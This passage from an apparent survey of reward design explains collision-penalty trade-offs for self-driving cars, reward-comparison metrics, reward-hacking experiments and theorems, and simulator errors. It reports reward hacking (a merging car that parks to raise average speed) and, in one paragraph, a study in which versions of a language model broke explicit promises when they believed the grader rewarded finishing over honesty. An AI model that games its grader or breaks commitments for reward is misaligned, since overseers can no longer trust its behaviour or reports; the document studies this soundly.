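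Knox and colleagues also had to guess some speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are mostly hundreds of points wide, so other reasonable guesses would rarely change the ranking. One of the seven failures was a racing video game, and they say the standards of real roads should not apply to it. They added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted during training. With discounting, rewards that give credit for progress at every step would generally look worse, because the progress comes before the crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 300 steps ahead counts for only about a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

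### How many kilometres is a collision worth?

The indifference check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose progress earns $r$ points per kilometre, a collision costs $C$ points, and a parked car gets nothing. A car that drives $D$ kilometres per collision earns $rD$ and loses $C$, so driving and parking are equally good when

$$D = \frac{C}{r}.$$

With $r = 100$ and $C = 150$, the indifference point is 1.5 km per collision. A car that crashes every 2 km collects 200 points and loses 150, so it scores better than a parked one. Raising the indifference point to 100,000 km per collision would require a $C$ of 10 million.

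Whether crashing scores higher than parking also depends on the length of the route. A crash halfway along a route of length $L$ returns $rL/2 - C$, which is positive when $C/r$ is less than $L/2$. With an indifference point of 1.5 km, parking therefore scores higher on a 2 km route, but crashing halfway scores higher on a 4 km route. A designer who tries only short routes may miss the problem.

Real rewards also have time penalties and bonuses for arriving, so Knox and colleagues use a more general version. They look for the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which the gamble of setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

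$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the return of a run. For the intersection task, $-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$ gives $p \approx 0.835$, or about five safe crossings for every crash. Since each crossing is only about 20 metres long, the indifference point is 0.11 km per collision. For the crowd task it is 1.02 km, the strictest of the nine.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American 16- and 17-year-olds would crash while legally drunk by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often would still count as acceptable under the crowd reward. Police reports miss many minor bumps, and the estimate is rough, but neither problem comes close to explaining such a large gap.

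A car trained on the crowd reward won't necessarily crash every kilometre. With an indifference point of 1.5 km, a skilled policy accepts a collision only when avoiding it would lose more than 1.5 km worth of progress. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that this can happen when something blocks the road. If the reward deducts points for waiting, a long enough wait loses more points than driving into the obstacle. The intersection reward deducts 0.05 points per second of waiting, so waiting 200 seconds loses as many points as a collision. Training runs for that task lasted at most 60 seconds, so the problem would have stayed hidden until someone trained on longer runs.

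### Would a large penalty teach the car never to move?

The obvious objection to a penalty of 10 million points is that a beginner, which crashes often, would learn only to stay parked.

Knox and colleagues reply that staying parked is the correct choice for a car that drives so badly. They consider this a problem for the learning method to solve, either by starting from a reasonably good policy or by using the gradually rising penalty described earlier. They also argue that no fixed penalty suits every stage of training. With $r = 100$, a beginner that crashes every 10 km will keep driving only if the collision penalty is below 1,000 points. A penalty of 900 gets the car moving, but even once it is an expert, it will still score higher by colliding whenever avoiding the collision would lose more than 9 km of progress.

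Knox and colleagues do not test this reply experimentally and list a demonstration as future work. A gradual penalty also doesn't solve the statistical problem that collisions are rare. At 50 km/h, a car that crashes once in 100,000 km drives for 2,000 hours between collisions, so the learner has very little data on the event that most affects its return.

### What the reward leaves out, and for whom

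Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving objective should cover: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. In their judgement, which they acknowledge is subjective, all ten rewards left out at least one. A reward doesn't account for what it omits, so a car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may accelerate and brake hard without penalty.

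Counting something twice also distorts the objective. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, the reward penalises damage to the car twice. The designer can't delete either term, because only the collision term covers injuries and only the repair term covers wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and repair costs, then counting repair costs in only one of the two terms.

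Even progress is hard to define. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer to commute in the second taxi.

Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators all have a stake in how a car drives, and the right balance between their interests may differ by region. One proposal in the survey is to express every outcome in money, so that designers can add them up without inventing weights, though someone must still decide whose costs and benefits to include. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life, a figure based on small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, the indifference point for fatal crashes is then 11.6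 million km.

Official measures cover even less. Knox and colleagues describe California's requirement that companies report *miles per disengagement*, where a disengagement means that the autonomous mode switched off or a safety driver took over. The figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how serious an accident the driver prevented. It also depends on the driver's caution, because a driver who takes over early lowers the miles per disengagement but may raise the miles per collision. Looking at both numbers helps, and miles per fatality partly reflects severity, but each measure covers only distance and one kind of bad event.

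It is hard to tell whether reward design for driving has improved since the survey. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues cites a dozen papers with a fixed collision penalty, which treats a slow bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and nine that leave out comfort. It also describes better designs, such as penalties that grow with impact speed or with the risk of an imminent collision. But the review mainly classifies reward terms, so it doesn't show whether fewer rewards would now give a crash a higher score than staying parked. It still lists a framework for validating rewards as future research.

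### Comparing two rewards without training

If a designer already has a trusted reward, a metric can measure how far a new one departs from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) develops such a metric because judging a reward by the policy it produces can mislead. The algorithm may fail to optimise a good reward, or a bad reward may produce a good policy by luck. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

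Their metric, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential-based shaping. It replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$, with

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m,$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ when both the action and the next state are drawn at random from fixed distributions, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random states. If someone has added a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs, and everything involving $\Phi$ cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up rewards over a broad sample of transitions and reports the distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Rewards that differ only in shaping, scale or a constant have distance 0, and exact opposites have distance 1.

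Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits the regret from optimising one when the other is the true reward. The bound is $16K\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward and $K$ depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound can be very loose. The 4-by-4 version of Hungry Thirsty has 64 states and six actions, so with uniform sampling the guaranteed value of $K$ is $64^2 \times 6 = 24{,}576$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on the distance is then about 39 million times the size of the reward. EPIC did predict the success of trained policies in experiments, so it is more useful in practice than the bound implies.

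EPIC may also compare learned rewards inaccurately because it evaluates them on transitions that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that such transitions lie outside the reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

The larger limitation is the need for a trusted reward, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in the largest group that agrees. This helps only if the methods don't make the same mistake.

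### Using people's rankings as the reference

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the trusted reward with a person's ranking of runs. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* goes through pairs of runs and counts the $P$ pairs that the reward and the person order the same way and the $Q$ pairs that they order oppositely:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

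$X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's judgment. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score for infinitely long runs if the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

In the driving example, a safe trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of outcomes, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The indifference calculation shows that this reward still ranks driving above parking at any crash rate below one in six trips. The coefficient counts disagreements but doesn't measure how serious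 they are, so it can't replace the indifference check.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between rewards. Eleven practitioners worked on Hungry Thirsty with a ranking of 12 runs and had to pick the better of two rewards. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The study was small, and the ranking came from the task's true score rather than from a human expert, who would need time to produce one and might make mistakes.

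Harder tasks may also need many more comparisons. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 runs, which make 66 pairs, agreed closely with those from 1,200 runs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient on different-sized subsets of 400 preferences from a racing game, and found that it reliably predicted which trained agents people would prefer only when the subset was large enough. The system's design runs had collected at most 40 preferences, so the coefficient probably did not help them much.

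Researchers often avoid this problem by using a benchmark's known reward as the reference. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) did so to test rewards written by a language model. For a traffic task whose true reward was the average speed, the model received a detailed description of the objective and wrote a reward that scored 1.00. For an insulin-dosing task with a more complicated objective, the model's reward scored only 0.21 with a similarly detailed description and 0.16 with no description of the objective. Each condition had three attempts, and their scores varied widely, so the difference between 0.21 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

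## What does a capable learner do with a flawed objective?

Checks on paper will miss some flaws in the reward, so the learner will train on a flawed reward. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy objective through behaviour that does badly on the true one, as the circling bicycle did. A stronger learner may or may not make this worse. Given a slightly wrong driving reward, it might drive better, or it might find a flaw that a weaker learner missed.

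In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulators. They trained policies of varying capability on each one, then scored the policies on a second reward that represented what the designers really wanted.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds, which they illustrate with a city that wants short commutes and low emissions.

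- **Wrong weights:** the reward has the right terms in the wrong balance. The city penalises hard acceleration, which causes emissions, but too lightly.
- **Wrong concept:** the reward measures something else in place of what people want. The city rewards a high average speed instead of a short average commute.
- **Wrong scope:** the reward covers too small an area or too short a time. The city monitors speed only on highways, which pushes the congestion onto local streets.

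In the traffic simulator, the policy controls some of the cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. In the epidemic simulator, the policy tightens or loosens social distancing rules in a population based on Austin, Texas. The third simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river.

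Pan and colleagues measured capability mainly by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator.

| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Kind | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too lightly | Weights | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too lightly | Weights | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Fell abruptly |
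| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Fell abruptly |
| Epidemic | Health costs penalised too lightly | Weights | Did not fall |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | Did not fall |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost of treatment | Concept | Fell gradually |

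For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true objective, even though they typically scored higher on the proxy. In the regret identity, the optimisation error shrank, but the objective error at the learned policy grew by more. In four of the five, true performance fell suddenly at some network size, when the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. A team that tests a reward on small networks and then scales up would get little warning of the drop.

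Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways, each in one simulator. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even with the reward that put too little weight on smooth movement. In traffic, rounding the policy's accelerations less coarsely lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, more testing of the population gave the policy better information but slightly lowered the true reward. The proxy score stayed about the same in the traffic and epidemic experiments, so they don't show a learner gaining on the proxy at the expense of the true objective.

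Some of the results also depend on what counts as the true objective. In the insulin case, the true objective is the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At these prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose, a result that a patient with good insurance might still consider excellent care.

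Similarly, in the epidemic case, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward included a political penalty, and restrictions are unpopular when infections aren't visible.

### The car that never merges

In the merging example, an autonomous car on a ramp has to join a straight motorway full of simulated human drivers. The policy takes as input the position and speed of its own car and of the cars just ahead and behind, and outputs its own car's acceleration. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars.

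When the objective was average traffic speed, small networks controlling a car learned to merge onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the motorway had far more cars than the ramp and they no longer had to slow down for merging cars. But the stopped car never finished its trip, so the average commute became much longer.

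Average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. In an invented example, 20 cars are on the motorway, one is on the ramp, and each has 3 km to drive. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 drive at 25 metres per second and arrive after 120 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 drive at 30 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds, and the average speed rises from 25 to $20 \times 30/21 \approx 28.6$ metres per second. Once the stopped car has waited 520 seconds, the average commute is back to 120 seconds, and it keeps getting longer as the car waits. One stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own small share, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time has no upper limit.

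The small networks served the commuters better only because they were worse at raising the average speed. A designer could have found the flaw on paper by comparing a run in which the car merges with one in which it parks, as Knox and colleagues did for crashes, but only if the designer had already thought that the car might park.

### Why four of the rewards did no harm

The clearest explanation concerns the Riverraid reward that penalised shooting. It paid the policy for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which are worth points. The same skill raised both rewards. (Some policies also exploited a bug that held the plane still while the game ran on, which is a fault in the simulator.)

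To explain reward hacking more generally, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of a policy. The pairs with a high correlation showed no reward hacking, and the pair with a negative correlation, average speed in the merging task, showed the most. However, several proxies with a positive correlation also led to hacking. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies early in training, so a designer who checks a reward on early runs will tend to overestimate how well it agrees with the true objective after training.

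Three of the four harmless rewards had wrong weights. A reward with wrong weights still contains every term that people care about, and the experiments with simulated arms showed that a weight can be far off without much effect if there is little to trade against it. But too light a penalty on lane changes did cause harm, and nine examples are too few to tell which kind of flaw is most dangerous. Pan and colleagues also chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

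### Which proxies are always safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a policy on a proxy reward is guaranteed not to make it worse on the true reward. They call the two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

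Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is safe if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

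Randomness makes even the first proxy unsafe. A robot that cleans the attic on nine days out of ten, and does nothing on the tenth, averages 0.9 points a day on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 a day on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is *trivial*. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return. The result applies when the learner can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

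The reason is that return is linear. Let $F$ be the list of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of each reward times its visit count, so each reward points in one direction in the space of visit counts, and returns increase in that direction. Let $a$ be the direction of the true reward and $b$ that of the proxy, both restricted to changes that some policy can produce, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Now change the visit counts by a small multiple of

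$$d = \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert} - \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}.$$

The proxy return changes in proportion to $b \cdot d = \lVert b\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$, which is positive, so it rises. The true return changes in proportion to $a \cdot d = -\lVert a\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$, which is negative, so it falls. The only exception is $\theta = 0$, when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Random policies matter because they leave room to change the visit counts slightly in any direction.

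Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't rule out reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies, such as ten controllers that engineers have already vetted, has at least one nontrivial proxy that is unhackable but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's proxy is unhackable.

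### How much the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will make it, because a learner doesn't move in the direction $d$. If the learner could move its visit counts straight in the proxy's direction $b$, the true return would change in proportion to $\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta$, which is positive whenever the angle $\theta$ is below 90 degrees. Optimizing a roughly correct proxy would therefore improve the true return at first.

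The true return may start to fall once the policy reaches the edge of what is physically possible, because the policy can then raise the proxy further only by moving along that edge. This would explain why the true reward in some experiments first rises with the proxy and then falls. The explanation is idealised, however, because neural-network training adjusts the network's weights and doesn't take the straightest path in visit counts.

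Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because a pair of policies counts as evidence of hackability even if the loss is tiny or no learner would ever find them. In their example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing robot's reward ranks clean plates above solving climate change, because the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weigh each policy by the chance that training reaches it. In practice, they advise limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy before deploying it.

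### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a learner fully optimises a proxy objective. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, such as a car's speed, comfort and fuel economy, and always prefer more of each. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. Limited resources restrict all the attributes jointly through a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

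Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled.

A flawed objective isn't always disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

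Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The true utility is the sum of all four, 16, while the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, 2. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, all four values reach 5, and the true utility peaks at 20. When the optimiser finishes, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. The proxy has risen to 14.1, but the true utility has also ended at 14.1, lower than at the start.

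In this example, the damage is limited because no attribute falls below zero. The second theorem covers cases without such a limit. It assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns and still uses up resources. Under this assumption, for any outcome, however bad, fully optimising an incomplete proxy leads to one at least as bad if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

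Both assumptions are weaker for physical machines. The omitted attribute can't always fall very far. For example, a car's brakes and tyres limit how uncomfortable the ride can get. Engineers can also set a lower limit with a constraint, which protects an attribute even if the reward leaves it out. Attributes compete only once the learner has no inefficiency left to remove. Until then, a clumsy controller can often become faster and smoother at the same time, as the Riverraid policies got better at both surviving and scoring.

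Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. The first is to have the machine keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has written down. The second is to keep updating the proxy. At each stage, people include the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource, and they change the list or stop the machine before this ranking changes. For this to work, the machine must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to keep up. An engineer who reweights the objective after each test run is doing something similar, as long as the runs are short and the tests show what the reward omits.

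### Staying close to a trusted policy

A plant often already has a controller, and people know roughly how well it works. They can use it as a *trusted policy* and raise an alarm when a new policy behaves very differently. Pan and colleagues tried this in the traffic and epidemic simulators, with small or medium-sized networks as the trusted policies. Their detectors compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to each action in the same situations.

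No detector worked well in every test. For average speed in the merging task, a detector based on the mean difference over a run gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one only 53% of the time, where 50% is chance. A detector based on the range of the differences did so 71% of the time. The range detector was also much better in the epidemic task (88% against 45%), but worse when the traffic reward had the wrong scope (57% against 75%). Each test involved only 10 to 23 policies.

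A designer can penalise unusual behaviour during training instead of checking for it afterwards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives this approach a firmer basis by defining reward hacking less strictly. A reward is a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the trusted one. This definition excludes policies that are merely suboptimal, as well as failures of rewards that were uncorrelated with the true one.

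The correlation limits how much harm the proxy can do nearby. Let $T$ be the true reward and $P$ the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy. Then $P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward. For a new policy $\pi$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right),$$

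where $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the trusted policy's. It is the average of $(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the trusted policy's visits, where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are how often each policy visits a given state and action. The inequality holds because the new policy can't raise the average of $Z$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Suppose the correlation is $r = 0.8$ and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that made up half of the trusted policy's time, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the true reward must rise by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If those situations made up only a fifth of the trusted policy's time, $\chi^2$ is 4 and the bound drops to $-0.25$, so the true reward may have fallen. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$,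 with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. A weaker correlation increases $\lambda$, which keeps the new policy closer to the trusted one.

This penalty compares the states that policies visit as well as their actions, which matters in control because small differences in action add up. A car that brakes slightly harder at every step can end up standing still. If the trusted policy never stops on the ramp, a policy that parks there has an infinite $\chi^2$, and the penalty rules it out. The penalty also rules out any better manoeuvre that the trusted policy never makes. Estimating $r$ requires true scores for at least some of the trusted policy's behaviour.

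*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework. Robust optimisation here means choosing the policy that earns the most under the worst true reward with the given correlation with the proxy. This can give a stronger guarantee than the inequality. In the example with $\chi^2 = 1$, the worst case is a gain of 0.8 standard deviations rather than 0.5, because all of the change in visits raised the proxy and none of it lowered the part of the true reward that the proxy misses.

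### Models that aim at their grader

A language model may come to represent the process that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader, the automated process that scores it, rewards. They trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. A version from late in a training run without safety training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect may not be general, because vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate it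 with the open model Olmo 3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. A separate toy model, in *Physics of RL*, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Engineers usually train a motor controller on a single task, and its network has no evident concept of a grader, so reward-seeking in this sense probably doesn't carry over. The detection problem does carry over, because two policies that behave identically wherever the proxy and the true objective agree will earn the same reward in those situations. To tell them apart, testers need situations where the two objectives conflict, such as a ramp where parking the car raises the average speed.

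## How do models of a physical system go wrong?

Even with a flawless objective, a learner can end up with a bad controller if it trained in a simulator that gets the physics wrong. Engineers build one kind of simulator by writing down equations of motion and filling in masses, friction coefficients and delays, so its errors come from the equations and the numbers. The other kind is a model fitted to recorded data, which may contain no physics. Its errors come from gaps in the data and from what the fitting procedure optimizes.

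### Simulators built from physics

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* groups physics simulator errors by whether they arise in dynamics, sensing, actuation, or the design of the whole system. The cart can illustrate several of them. Bryson's rule gave it gains of $k_p = 100$ and $k_d \approx 14$, which are optimal for a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track with a motor that delivers its force instantly.

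The simplest error is a wrong parameter. If someone releases the 1 kg cart 10 cm from the mark, it overshoots by about 4 mm before it settles. If the cart really weighs 2 kg, it overshoots by about 16 mm with the same controller. Mass is easy to check with a scale, but friction and aerodynamic drag are harder to measure and can change over time.

Contact and friction cause trouble even when the engineer knows they matter. Suppose a resting cart needs a push of 2 N to overcome static friction on the track. The controller pushes with less than 2 N whenever the cart is within 2 cm of the mark, so a cart that stops there stays there. Contact between a gripper and an object is more complicated, because surfaces deform and switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators model this contact as single points or springs to save computing time, so an object that stays in the gripper in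 simulation may slip out in reality.

Some effects have no term in the model's equations, so no choice of parameters can reproduce them. Few simulators model the battery, for example. When a walking robot accelerates several joints at once, the battery voltage drops and the motors can't produce the torque that the policy learned to rely on. Simulators also commonly omit bending links, worn gears and warm motors.

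Motors also respond late. If the cart's force approaches the commanded value with a time constant $\tau$, the cart's motion follows the characteristic equation $\tau s^3 + s^2 + k_d s + k_p = 0$, and it settles only if

$$\tau < \frac{k_d}{k_p} \approx 0.14 \text{ seconds}.$$

A model can go wrong by leaving out parts of the real system. For example, a controller may be optimal in a simulator where a cart's motor responds instantly, but with a slower motor, the cart overshoots its target by more on each swing. On commercial robots, the manufacturer's firmware may also add filters and limits that the engineer can't inspect.

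Sensor models tend to oversimplify measurement errors. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each measurement, but a real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses data at the edges of objects, which is often where a robot needs to grasp.

Finally, a simulator has to divide time into steps. Suppose a spring holds the cart so that it oscillates freely at $\omega = 10$ radians per second. The simple update rule from the first section, with a time step $h$, multiplies the cart's energy by $1 + h^2\omega^2$ at every step. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the energy grows 2.7-fold in one second, while a real cart gains none. A policy rewarded for speed could exploit this false energy gain. Shorter steps or a better integration method reduce the error but take more computation.

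The survey's system design category includes communication delays and safety stops that exist only on the hardware. It also includes a fault in the objective, since a simulated reward may depend on exact collision data that no sensor on the robot provides. The reward then changes when the policy moves to the real robot. Engineers can cope with many of these errors by calibrating the simulator or varying its parameters during training, as a later section explains.

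### Models learned from data

A fitted model doesn't need equations for friction or batteries, because the recordings already include their effects. But it is reliable only in the range of states and actions that the recordings cover. In classical system identification, engineers choose test motions to cover that range, while a learning controller mostly collects data on its way to the goal. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues trained models on data from a controller's own runs, and the models' error on data from the rest of the state space grew rapidly during training.

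Most dynamics models learn to predict one step ahead, but a planner or simulator feeds each prediction back in to get the next. Suppose the model makes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and existing errors grow by a factor of at most $L$. The error $e_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies

$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1).$$

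After 50 steps, the limit is about $10\varepsilon$ if $L = 0.9$ and $50\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$, but over $1{,}100\varepsilon$ if $L = 1.1$. A balanced pole behaves like the last case, because a small tilt grows. A one-step accuracy that is enough for one machine can therefore be far too low for another.

Training a model on its own predictions is meant to teach it to recover from their errors, but *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can backfire. The recorded action and outcome belong to the real state. If the model starts from a slightly wrong predicted state but must still reproduce the recorded outcome, it learns a transition that never happened and starts to follow the robot's actions less faithfully. *RoboWorld*'s compromise is to let the model take one small step with its own output and to mix in real recordings. On a dataset of a robot pushing objects, this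 method scored 0.077 on a measure of visual error beyond the training length, compared with 0.106 to 0.112 for four other methods.

One-step training is still sound in principle. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, from a Bayesian standpoint, one-step transitions hold all the information a learner needs. But the policy must then account for everything the model is still unsure about, which is generally intractable.

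More data won't correct a model if the logs are *confounded*, meaning that an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose an operator pushes a loaded 10 kg cart with 10 N and an empty 1 kg cart with 1 N, and nobody logs the load. The cart accelerates at 1 metre per second squared every time, so a model fitted to this log can predict it perfectly while treating force as having no effect on acceleration. A million more pushes by the same operator wouldn't correct this error, but a few pushes with randomly chosen forces would reveal it. Juliani and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty when they learned shaping potentials from robots with better sensors.

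Even without a hidden cause, a log can lack the information needed to predict what other actions would have done. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *World Models Dream of Success* that if each situation appears in the data with only one action, a model can fit every outcome without learning how the action affects the outcome.

### Why a more accurate model can control worse

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its predictions on held-out data. A probabilistic model predicts a distribution over possible next states, and its *log-likelihood* is the average logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the observed next states. Lambert and colleagues pointed out that the controller maximises reward instead, and called this discrepancy *objective mismatch*.

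To test whether models with a higher likelihood lead to better control, researchers trained 1,000 models for cart-pole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A planner then used each model to control the task, and the researchers compared the average reward over ten trials with the model's likelihood. When likelihood was measured on data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to come with higher reward, but with a lot of scatter. When it was measured on data from the whole state space, there was no clear trend.

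The second result is less surprising than the first, because a good controller doesn't need to visit most of the states in the whole-space data, which hardly overlapped with the data from the learner's own runs. But in another experiment, Lambert and colleagues trained probabilistic cart-pole models on whole-space data, and the reward peaked and then declined while the prediction error on held-out data was still slowly falling. An engineer who kept the model with the lowest prediction error would have ended up with a worse controller.

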